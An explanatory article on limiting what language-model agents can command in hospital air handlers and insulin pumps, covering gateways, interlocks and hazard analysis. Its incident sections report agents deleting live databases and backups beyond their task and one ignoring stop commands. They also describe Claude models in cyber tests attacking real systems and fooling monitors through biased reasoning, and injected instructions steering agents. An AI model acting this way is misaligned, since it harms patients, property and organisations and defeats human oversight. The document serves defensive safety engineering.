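# Limiting what language-model agents can do to building and clinical equipment

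## How a language model comes to command equipment

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Most agents work on documents, code and databases. Some now have tools that control actuators, devices that produce physical changes on command, such as valves, dampers, compressors and pump motors. Language models sometimes choose wrongly, and nobody can remove a dose of insulin once a pump has delivered it. Engineers who connect an agent to such equipment therefore add bounds, which are mechanisms outside the model that restrict which of its commands take effect.

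Using language models to command equipment is a new practice. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) and found none that reported sustained operation in a building. In medicine, the work has been limited to simulators. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained language models to run a simulated insulin pump, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiabAgent*, gave general-purpose models control of simulated pumps, insulin pens and glucose sensors. However, the software that links an agent to real building equipment is already free to download.

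### Feedback control and two running examples

Nearly all of this equipment works by feedback. A controller measures a quantity, compares it with a setpoint (the target value that it tries to hold), moves an actuator so as to shrink the difference, and measures again. A common rule in buildings is proportional-integral control. For a cooling valve it reads

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt,

where u is the valve opening and e is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past error, so that a small lasting offset keeps opening the valve until the offset disappears. K_p and K_i are constants that an engineer tunes to the plant.

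The first running example is a hospital's air-handling and chilled-water system. An air handler draws in outdoor and returned air, filters it, blows it across a coil carrying cold water and sends it through ducts to wards and operating rooms. A chiller cools the water, and pumps circulate it. The most important setpoints are the temperatures of the air leaving the air handler, often about 13 °C, and of the chilled water, often about 7 °C.

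The second example is an insulin pump with a glucose sensor. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from outside the body. The pump delivers it under the skin as a slow background flow, called the basal rate, and as larger single doses, called boluses. The sensor reports glucose every five minutes. Insulin lowers glucose for hours after delivery, and the pump cannot remove it. If a dose was too large, the remedy is to stop further delivery and raise glucose, usually with sugary food or drink, and in an emergency with glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose.

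### From the tool call to the valve

Suppose the agent decides to raise the hospital's supply-air setpoint from 13 to 15 °C. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose current rules appear in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A client program first requests a list of tools from a tool server. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The client passes the list to the model, which generates text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The client then sends this to the server as a call.

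For physical equipment, the tool server acts as a gateway that translates the call into the equipment's protocol, which in buildings is often BACnet. According to Chipkin's *BACnet WriteProperty Service*, a BACnet write contains the target object, the property to change, the new value and an optional priority. The air handler's controller then applies the write or returns an error.

Others, such as a schedule program or a technician, may be writing to the same point as the agent. BACnet settles such conflicts with 16 priority slots, as the OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* explains. The value in the occupied slot with the highest priority takes effect. Slot 1, the highest, is for manual life-safety commands, and a write without a priority goes to slot 16, the lowest. The agent's 15 °C can therefore arrive correctly and change nothing because a technician's value has higher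 priority. For properties that BACnet does not class as commandable, the device ignores the priority.

If the new setpoint does take effect, the air is now colder than the target, so the controller begins to close the chilled-water valve. Less cold water passes through the coil and the air warms. The controller keeps adjusting the valve, using readings from a temperature probe in the duct, until the air reaches 15 °C. The reply "success" to the agent's original call confirms only that the setpoint was written. To get the resulting temperature, the agent has to call a tool that reads the probe. Likewise, a request to the pump does not guarantee that the full dose is delivered. In the simulator that Li and colleagues built, a blocked tube or a suspended pump makes the delivered dose smaller than the requested one.

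The gateway is the first place on this path where ordinary software can refuse a command. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs, and it lists an out-of-range value among the errors a server should return so that the model can correct itself. It leaves the range to whoever writes the server, and practice varies considerably. The free *BACnet MCP Server* on PyPI offers a write tool that takes a network address, a port, an object, a property and a value, with no range for the value. *rusty-bacnet-mcp* (jscott3201, 2026) refuses every write by default until an operator switches writing on. Lists of permitted points and caps on priority were still only planned in May 2026.

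Even a gateway that checks ranges may use limits that have little to do with the equipment. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built an adapter for Modbus, an industrial protocol, that rejects any value outside 0 to 65,535, the limits of a 16-bit register. This check stops garbled numbers but would admit a water temperature that wrecks the plant. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) goes further and requires a declared unit, type and permission for each device function, with a range where the device's author sets one. Yang gives the example of a model that is asked to "raise the temperature to 72" and sends 72 to a device that works in degrees Celsius.

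### Supervisory and direct control

In the walk-through, the agent chose a setpoint and a faster controller drove the valve's actuator. This is supervisory control. Under direct control, the agent would have commanded the valve position itself. Jung (2026), in *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, uses the same distinction to classify building control points. Zone temperature setpoints, airflow setpoints and on/off commands for equipment are supervisory, while commands to dampers, valves and compressors are direct. Jung adds that a point listed in a building's digital description may be closed to outside programs, so the description gives only an upper limit on what an agent can control.

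| | Hospital air handler | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to control | Supply-air temperature | Blood glucose |
| Actuator | Chilled-water valve | Pump motor |
| Supervisory command | Supply air at 15 °C | New glucose target for the pump's own dosing algorithm |
| Direct command | Valve 40% open | Bolus of 2 units |
| Time for the effect to develop | Minutes in the duct, longer in the rooms | Hours |

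Speed is the main reason for the division. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of control systems that include a language model, places the inner control loop at milliseconds and the model's decisions at seconds to minutes. Building loops typically recompute about once a second, which is still faster than a model call. Between calls, the last values stay in force, and only the local controller responds when a door opens or a pump trips. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, the agent decided once an hour, with a few extra decisions in response to events. Checking every command at the gateway adds almost no delay, since the Modbus adapter of Xavier and colleagues typically took 1.4 milliseconds on a local test device.

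Supervisory control also preserves whatever stability the local controller had. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast loop, and are weakest where it commands actuators directly. But even a good local controller will accurately hold a bad setpoint. If the agent sets the chilled water to 12 °C, the chiller will deliver it, and nothing in the loop checks whether the hospital can tolerate that temperature.

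### What the agent can send and what is safe

An agent's tools determine its action space A, the set of all commands it can send. With the PyPI gateway, A includes writes to every writable property of every BACnet device on the reachable network, because the agent supplies the address. A tool that accepts only one number for one setpoint gives a far smaller A. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory prototype that takes this narrower approach. Each module has its own tool server, and only that server holds the machine's address.

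Let s be the state of the system. For a building, s includes temperatures, valve positions, the weather and which rooms are in use. For the pump, it includes the patient's glucose and the insulin still active in the body. The safe subset A_safe(s) contains each command a in A that, if it takes effect in state s, still allows later commands to keep the system out of every harmful condition. The definition includes later commands because harm can be delayed. For example, a bolus may cause harm two hours after every reading looked normal.

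A dose calculation shows how strongly the safe subset depends on s. The rule-based controller that Li and colleagues used for comparison computes a correction dose, when glucose is above target, as

dose = max(0, (G − G_target) / ISF − IOB).

G is the measured glucose, ISF is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces, and IOB ("insulin on board") is the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. Take a patient at 250 mg/dL with a target of 110 and an ISF of 50. With no insulin on board, the dose is 2.8 units. If 2.5 units remain from a bolus given an hour ago, the dose is 0.3 units. An agent that overlooks the earlier bolus makes the same tool call, for 2.8 units, that would be correct with no insulin on board. The patient then has 5.3 units still to act, enough to lower glucose by 265 mg/dL, which is more than the starting level of 250.

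At the hospital, chilled water at 12 °C may be harmless on a cool, dry night. But on a humid afternoon, the cooling coil would be too warm to condense enough moisture out of the air, and the operating rooms would become damp.

The tool's description doesn't change with these conditions. The PyPI gateway describes its write tool as "Writes a BACnet object property on a remote device" all year. MCP lets a server change its list of tools and notify clients, so an operator could withdraw a write tool during maintenance. But this adjusts A only coarsely, while A_safe(s) changes with the weather and with every meal.

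Some devices accept different commands at different times. Li and colleagues define the pump's set of actions as depending on the device and the visible history, and their interface checks each command against dose steps, dose limits, the minimum interval between boluses and the state of the device. The commands it accepts can still differ widely from the safe ones, because the pump's records omit much of what is happening in the body. In one simulated episode, insulin leaked at the infusion site, and during the first leak only 15% of each dose reached the patient. The agent requested 60 boluses over three days. The interface delivered 59 and refused one for coming too soon, while the patient's glucose stayed far too high. The patient needed a new infusion set each time the leak came back, but the agent changed it only once. Both the agent and any bound on its commands depend on measurements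 of the true state s, and those measurements may be late or wrong.

### Four kinds of bound

An interlock is a device or fixed logic that blocks or stops equipment when a dangerous condition is present, regardless of the commands the equipment receives. For example, a thermostat can stop an air handler's fan when the air at the coil nears freezing.

An envelope is the permitted range of a command, including limits on how fast, how often and for how long it may change. The supply-air setpoint might have an envelope of 12 to 16 °C and be allowed to change by at most 1 °C in any 15 minutes.

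A runtime monitor is a program that checks commands and measurements during operation. It can reject a command or switch control from the agent to a simple, trusted program called a fallback controller. On the pump, a monitor could block any bolus while glucose readings are missing.

A shield is a monitor that engineers compute from a formal model and a safety rule. It permits an action only if the system can still follow the rule afterward. For example, if the rule forbids glucose below 70 mg/dL, the shield refuses an insulin dose, even when the current reading is normal, if the model predicts a low that no later action could prevent.

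These mechanisms approximate A_safe(s) using different amounts of information. A fixed envelope uses no information about the current state, so it protects in every state only if every value inside it is safe in every state. An engineer can usually find such a range for a supply-air setpoint. No such range exists for insulin, because any dose endangers someone whose glucose is already low and falling, while withholding insulin endangers someone who has had none for many hours. Limits on the pump therefore have to use measurements or leave some risk.

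### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a bound

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to put the restrictions in its prompt. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) reprints the prompt of a deployed home-automation agent, which tells the model to use only entities in the supplied device list. A hospital's prompt might forbid supply air above 16 °C.

An instruction in the prompt affects the model's output, which is sampled from a probability distribution. Du and Chan point out that identical prompts can yield different outputs. The chance that a harmful command takes effect is the chance that the model issues it, multiplied by the chance that the command, once issued, reaches the actuator. An instruction makes the model less likely to issue the command, perhaps by a great deal. A working bound stops every command it covers from reaching the actuator, whatever the model or prompt.

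If an instruction reduces the chance of a forbidden command to one in 10,000 per decision, an agent that decides hourly, or 8,760 times a year, still has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.9999^8760) of issuing at least one such command in a year. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster in unusual situations, such as a sensor fault or a heat wave, when the equipment also has the least margin for error.

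Model suppliers offer stricter control over the form of a command. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's sampling so that the arguments always match the tool's schema, which rules out malformed calls. Schema enforcement does not necessarily cover numerical ranges, however. AWS lists numerical minimum and maximum among the schema features that its constrained output does not support, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a function that moves unsupported constraints into the field descriptions. If an engineer writes a ceiling of 16 °C as a schema constraint, it can therefore become text that the model reads but that does not restrict its output, so the gateway has to check the number itself.

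The model also reads its instructions alongside text from other people, such as work orders and device labels, and some of that text may contain instructions too. Yang tested this with a smart lamp, five language models and a set of adversarial prompts, which together produced 675 tool calls. The models often avoided invalid commands on their own. When a prompt demanded a brightness of 200, they mostly sent 100, the maximum. But when prompts asked them to reboot the lamp, which they had no permission to do, they issued 138 reboot calls. The plain MCP schema check let all 138 through, while Yang's gateway, which checked the permission before sending anything to the device, blocked them all. In a separate group of prompts with planted instructions, the models obeyed and issued seven more reboot calls, which the gateway also blocked.

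## Tracing each command to the harm it could do

Before engineers can limit an agent's commands, they have to list the commands it can issue and trace each one to the worst harm it could cause. ISO 14971, a risk-management standard for medical devices, gives them terms for describing harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk fields, helps them find the circumstances in which an ordinary command becomes dangerous.

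### The command inventory

The inventory has a row for every point the agent can write to. Each row records the possible harm, how severe it would be, how soon it would occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and what besides the agent would stop it.

An agent can usually send more commands than its job suggests. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) gives the example of linking OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to the home-automation system Home Assistant, which gives the agent authority over lights, heating and cooling, and door locks all at once. A free add-on described in *Control Home Assistant via Telegram AI agent* makes such a link and also covers switches and electric-car charging.

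In a hospital, the engineer should start from what the gateway's credentials and network can reach, because the tool descriptions may leave a lot out. A general write tool like the PyPI gateway's can also write to properties that few people think of as commands. For example, a BACnet sensor has an "out of service" property. Setting it detaches the reported value from the probe and lets a client write a different value. If an agent did this to the supply-air sensor, the valve controller would respond to a false temperature. Alarm limits are often writable too. The inventory should include these properties because writing to them can disable the protection that another row relies on.

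An agent that can run code or open network connections can also reach devices that are not on its tool list. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised outer network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The test shows that leaving a device off the tool list gives little protection if the agent can reach it over the network. It does not measure how often a maintenance agent, which has no such objectives, would stray from its task.

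### From hazard to harm

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers identify a medical device's hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work throughout the device's life (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed the standard as current in March 2025. It applies to insulin pumps and not to air handlers, but its terms work for both.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* adds the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a hazardous situation and then to harm. In the overdose example from the previous section, the hazard is insulin. The patient is in a hazardous situation once the pump has delivered the second bolus, although the sensor still shows high glucose and will for some time. The harm, possibly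 a seizure or death, comes later. A bound can stop this sequence at the request or at the delivery, but once the insulin has been delivered, only treatment helps.

Risk, in the definition that Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* quotes, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Analysts often split the probability into two factors:

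P(harm) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If an operating room's fan stops during surgery, P₂ is small, since most such interruptions would not cause an infection. For the overdose, P₂ is high unless someone notices.

P₁ is the difficult factor, because it depends on how often the agent errs. Honeywell's technology chief says in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that customers demand 99.9999% accuracy while frontier models "could be at 85%". The 85% is an executive's impression, and accuracy varies greatly with the task. Accuracy of 99.9999% would also be hard to demonstrate. After n decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show fewer than one error in a million, an engineer would need about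 three million faultless decisions, which would take an agent that decides hourly about 342 years.

ISO's (2020) guidance to the standard has a clause on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The cautious course is to assume that a language-model agent will eventually send every command it can, and at a bad moment. The engineer then ranks the rows by severity and by what could still stop the command.

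### Four ways a command becomes unsafe

The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. One of its examples is an aircraft's automatic brake. Braking is necessary after landing and dangerous during takeoff, so an analyst cannot call the brake command safe or unsafe without stating when the aircraft brakes. The handbook distinguishes four cases:

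- the controller does not give a command that the situation needs;
- it gives a command that causes a hazard;
- it gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuous command too soon or applies it too long.

If the agent fails to request a correction bolus, glucose stays high for hours. If it requests 2.8 units when 2.5 units are still active, glucose falls too far. If a network fault delays the request by an hour, the dose may arrive after the patient has corrected by hand. Duration is a concern for the basal rate but not for a bolus, which is a single event. An agent might raise the basal rate during an illness and leave it raised after the patient recovers.

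The table applies the same categories to six commands. "Moderate" harm leaves no lasting injury, "serious" harm means lasting injury or the loss of a hospital service for days, and "critical" harm can kill. The times are rough estimates that assume typical building equipment and rapid-acting insulin. An engineer or clinician would replace them with figures for the actual equipment or patient.

| Command | Unsafe case | Harm and severity | Time until harm | Reversible? | What else would stop it |
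|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint | Given wrongly: 12 °C on a humid afternoon | Damp operating rooms, postponed surgery; moderate | Hours | Mostly | Humidity alarm, if staff respond |
| Outdoor-air damper position | Wrong duration: open into a freezing night | Burst coil, wards without conditioned air; serious | Minutes once air at the coil is below freezing | No, repair takes days | Freeze thermostat |
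| Operating-room fan off | Wrong time: during surgery | Wound infection; critical | Airflow stops within a minute or so, infection appears days later | Airflow yes, infection no | Airflow alarm |
| Correction bolus | Given wrongly: 2.8 units with 2.5 on board | Severe low glucose; critical | Two to three hours | No, but sugar or glucagon can counter it | Low-glucose alarm |
| Suspend insulin | Wrong duration: no restart | Ketoacidosis, an acid build-up in the blood; critical | Several hours | Early on, yes; later only in hospital | Suspension reminder, high-glucose alarm |
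| Meal bolus | Not given | High glucose; moderate | One to two hours | Yes, with a later dose | High-glucose alarm, the patient |

The estimate for the correction bolus comes from the earlier figures. At 50 mg/dL per unit, this patient's glucose falls from 250 to 70 mg/dL when 3.6 of the 5.3 units have acted, which usually takes two to three hours with rapid-acting insulin.

The time column decides who or what can serve as a safeguard. A safeguard works only if

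t_detect + t_respond + t_remedy < t_harm,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, to act, and for the action to take effect. A coil can freeze within minutes. An agent that decides hourly cannot correct its own mistake in that time, and a technician may arrive too late, so the safeguard has to be automatic. The overdose leaves more time. A program that compares the request with the insulin on board can refuse it immediately, and a patient who is awake can respond to an alarm with sugar. If the patient is asleep, t_respond may be hours.

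*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) specifies that, at this stage, the analyst records unsafe control actions without considering their causes or whether a safeguard exists. Otherwise, someone might leave a dangerous command off the list on the assumption that an alarm will catch it. The analyst fills in the last column of the inventory afterward and does not count the agent's own caution toward it.

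The next step in STPA is to look for causes. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists several causes, including a controller's incorrect understanding of the process, missing or inaccurate feedback, wrong outside information, conflicting commands from another controller, and faulty actuators. Any of these could produce the same insulin overdose. The agent may overlook an earlier bolus, the sensor may read too high, a caregiver may enter the wrong meal, a parent may give a dose by hand at the same moment, or the pump may deliver too much. Only the first is clearly the language model's mistake, so most of these causes would remain even with a better model.

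OECD's *Abbott Recalls 3 Million AI-Driven Glucose Sensors After Faulty Readings* (2025) records injuries and deaths linked to the sensors' readings. No language model was dosing these patients, but an agent doing so would have received the same readings. The missing safeguard was a requirement to check implausible readings against a second measurement, such as a finger-prick test, before acting on them.

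Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to software agents. They begin with the people an agent affects, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and reveals the user's medical appointment in the e-mail telling colleagues about the change. They convert the important losses into rules on data and on the order of tool calls, which a program outside the agent would enforce. The rules can forbid or require a sequence of calls, let a call through, or ask the user to confirm it. In a formal model of the calendar agent, an automated search found violations without the rules and none with them. The enforcing program was left to future work, and the example involved no physical device.

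Requiring commands to follow a set order would suit an insulin pump. If the agent requests a bolus, receives no reply and tries again, the patient may get two doses, each correct on its own. A rule that the agent must read the delivered amount before requesting another bolus would prevent this, provided the pump's record is up to date.

### What the incident records contain

A search found no cases in which a language-model agent had physically injured someone by acting on a building, a home, industrial plant or a patient. It covered the AI Incident Database's page *AI agent system users*, whose latest incident dates from early November 2026; two of that database's roundups; selected entries among the roughly 18,900 in the OECD incident monitor; and news reports from 2025 and 2026. It did not cover the US Food and Drug Administration's device reports, where an injury from an insulin pump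 would probably appear.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups 109 incidents that the database added from February to April 2026, and Atherton's later roundup groups 148 more from May to July. Across both, 25 incidents fall under physical-world systems, mostly vehicles and robots, with some vessels, public-warning systems and clinical systems.

This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few of them control equipment yet. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) also argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that current reporting processes, which rely largely on public information, are not sufficient for understanding agent incidents. A hospital that catches a bad setpoint in time has little reason to publish it. Software has also injured patients without any language model involved, as happened with the Therac-25 radiation machine and wrongly programmed infusion pumps.

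The nearest clinical case is AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026). At a hospital in Nevada, an AI system reportedly raised a sepsis alert that triggered urgent treatment, including intravenous fluids, for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. A nurse objected that the fluid could cause a dangerous overload, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The record does not describe the system as a language-model agent. The protocol started without a check for dialysis, and the nurse made that check instead.

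Atherton lists another similar incident, in which a US Navy unmanned vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving an inadvertent command. An interlock on the vessel's propulsion while another boat is close would guard against this, whoever or whatever sent the command.

Attackers have also used AI against industrial equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an intruder used Claude and GPT models against a Mexican water utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that attempts to log in to the control interface failed, so the login was the bound that kept the intruder from the controls. Another entry in the OECD monitor describes AI-written malicious code that gave attackers control of industrial systems. Those systems lacked a bound that refuses commands from unauthorized senders.

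### Agents that damaged live data

Most recorded damage by agents has been to files, databases and accounts. Those cases still matter for equipment because the agents had valid credentials and sent well-formed commands.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Atherton notes that the agent's task concerned only a staging environment, a copy for trying out changes. However, the agent's credentials were not restricted to that copy, and the backups were within its reach. An inventory of the agent's commands might have listed deletion as reversible because backups existed, but they were no safeguard because the agent could delete them too.

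The AI Incident Database contains several similar reports. In July, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran a test suite whose cleanup step emptied a table of users, because the address for the test database pointed to the live one. Later that month, a Claude Opus 5 agent gave a migration tool the address of a live database instead of the disposable one it required, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. In September, according to a user, a Claude Code agent working on isolated copies followed directory links into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. All three setups lacked the same limit, which is to give test sessions credentials that cannot open the live system. The same mistake in a building would be to configure a test-bench gateway with the address of a working air handler. Checking that each value is within range would limit the damage there but not prevent the mistake.

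Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. Atherton lists an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete the e-mails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite Yue's commands to stop. A stop command sent as a message is just more text for the model to process. The agent lacked a switch outside the model to cut off its tools.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Some wrong commands are deliberate. An injected instruction is text that an outsider places in material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the user. Researchers have steered smart-home devices through text that an assistant read. In May 2026, as Atherton lists, a user of the social network X reportedly used a disguised prompt to make a trading bot transfer tokens worth $200,000. A limit on the size of transfers would have capped the loss. Outsiders can also take over the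 agent's software directly. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes a flaw that let malicious websites hijack agents on people's own computers. The missing safeguard in that case was a check on who was sending the agent commands.

Injected instructions change the risk estimate because an attacker, unlike a random error, can wait for the humid afternoon or the freezing night. The worst-case environment in STPA's definition then becomes a realistic assumption. Doshi and colleagues point out that filters based on other models make detection more likely, but a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. The inventory should therefore also record whose text the agent reads before it writes to each point. If the hospital's agent reads work orders and can change the chilled-water setpoint, anyone able to file a work order can attempt that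 change.

### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As Anthropic explained in July, the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

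*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes what each model did. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, recognized that it was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and deleted some of its records. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered the error, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

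Anthropic first attributed the behavior to a mistaken belief that everything was simulated, but later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each of the incident's tool results in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

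Stronger signs that the internet was real did not reliably stop the model from acting outside its test environment. Anthropic added these signs and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns had followed. In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80%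 for Mythos 5.

In all four incidents, no network barrier separated the test from the internet, and Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented them. The Opus 4.7 runs also had no list of permitted targets, and the Opus 4.6 run had no working way to abort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers gave it internet access. Because that access was intentional, the missing safeguard was a limit on which systems the model could contact.

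An agent's belief about whether its surroundings are real cannot serve as a safeguard. Suppose a hospital tests its agent on a simulated air handler, and a technician later connects the same gateway to the live building without changing the prompt. The agent may try a risky damper position because its prompt still describes a simulation, and the real damper will move. The wiring and credentials should prevent a test gateway from reaching live equipment.

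A program that monitors the agent can make the same mistake. Some of the monitors Anthropic tried afterward read the model's written reasoning and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor for the air handler should check the damper command against the measured outdoor temperature, without relying on the agent's explanation.

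## Interlocks that the agent cannot change

Suppose the hospital's agent opens the outdoor-air damper to 80% on a freezing night and leaves it there. The gateway accepts the value, no monitor rejects it, and the technician is at the other end of the site. The only protection left against a burst coil is the freeze thermostat (freezestat), an interlock in the fan's power circuit. It works only if the agent cannot affect it through anything the agent can write to.

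### The main building interlocks

*Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes most of the interlocks below. The boiler details reflect common practice, but local codes vary.

| Interlock | What it senses | What it cuts | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezestat | Air below about 3 °C anywhere along a tube across the coil | Supply fan, outdoor air, or both | By hand |
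| Boiler high limit | Water temperature or steam pressure above a fixed limit | Fuel to the burner | Usually by hand |
| Boiler low-water cutoff | Water level too low | Fuel to the burner | Often automatic on the first device, by hand on the backup |
| Duct-pressure limit | Pressure too high after the fan, or too low before it | Fan | By hand |
| Electric duct-heater limits | No airflow, or air too hot | Heater current | One temperature limit automatic, the backup by hand |
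| Duct smoke detector | Smoke in the supply or return duct | Supply fan | By hand |

A freezestat is a long, thin tube of refrigerant strung across the coil. Outdoor and returned air often mix poorly, so one corner of a coil can freeze while the average air temperature is well above freezing. A probe at a single point might miss that corner, but the tube trips if any short section gets cold. In *TI 810-11* (1998), a US military design guide no longer in force, the trip stops the fan and returns the dampers to their normal positions. Someone then has to reset the freezestat at the device. The digital controller can read that the freezestat has tripped but cannot clear it.

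Manual reset is particularly useful with an agent, because software tends to retry. If the freezestat reset itself, the fan would restart as soon as the tube warmed up, with the damper still at 80%, and expose the coil to freezing air again.

A boiler's high limit is separate from the thermostat that normally controls the burner, so it still works if the thermostat sticks. The low-water cutoff uses a float or an electrode to stop the burner before the metal overheats. ASHRAE says any controls added on site must leave the boiler's safety controls working in every mode. An agent may therefore choose the water temperature, but it must have no command that keeps the burner firing past a limit.

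The duct-pressure limit protects the duct if it becomes blocked, for instance when fire dampers close while the fan is running. Cutting power to the fan may not be enough, because a large fan wheel keeps spinning and can still damage the duct. ASHRAE recommends adding relief doors or dampers in such cases.

Smoke detectors stop the supply fan so that it does not spread smoke through the building. Some buildings also have smoke control, which runs selected fans and moves dampers to keep smoke away from escape routes. An agent needs no write access to either function. When the building automation system handles smoke control, specifications typically require compliance with UL 864, a standard for fire-alarm control equipment, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to select a building automation system*.

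An interlock can trip correctly and still not prevent the damage. Ryan (2025), in *Software vs. Hardwired Interlocks*, describes an air handler whose cooling coil burst in the first cold snap after a controls upgrade. The freezestat had tripped and stopped the supply fan. However, a second fan in the outdoor-air duct kept blowing cold air onto the coil until it froze, causing nearly $20,000 in damage. The original design relied on a chain of three interlocks:

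- the freezestat stopped the supply fan, through wiring;
- the outdoor-air damper could open only while the supply fan was running, through software;
- the intake fan could run only while that damper was open, through wiring.

The contractor never programmed the middle link because they had assumed it was also wired. The repair added the missing program and new wiring between the fans. Before the repair, the system would have passed a test that only checked whether the freezestat stopped the supply fan. The test needs to confirm that cold air stops reaching the coil.

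### The Therac-25

Ryan regards wired interlocks as more reliable and easier to troubleshoot, but they usually cost more and handle only on/off conditions. Software is cheaper to change, which makes it tempting to move the protection there. The best-known argument against doing so is based on accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, with only 11 of the machines in use. Some patients died and others were seriously injured.

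The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons directly or use a much stronger electron beam to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks guarded against such errors. AECL relied more on software for this protection in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all the earlier machine's hardware safeguards.

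In 1986, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave overdoses to two patients in Tyler, Texas, after an operator quickly corrected a treatment entry and the software failed to carry the whole change through to the machine. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured. The error was discovered in the Therac-20 only after the Therac-25 accidents. Although the two machines differed in other ways, their histories are close to a controlled comparison of the same fault with and without hardware interlocks.

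AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification. When hospitals reported injuries, AECL told them that an overdose was impossible. The machine's dose detectors did not reveal the overdoses, because the intense beam saturated them and they showed a low dose. An interlock's sensor therefore has to keep working under accident conditions, which may be far outside the normal range.

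In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. The eventual changes included a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers who add computer control should keep the standard hardware interlocks. They also argue that software error was not the only cause of the accidents, and criticize the testing, the documentation, and the slow response to reports by AECL, the manufacturer.

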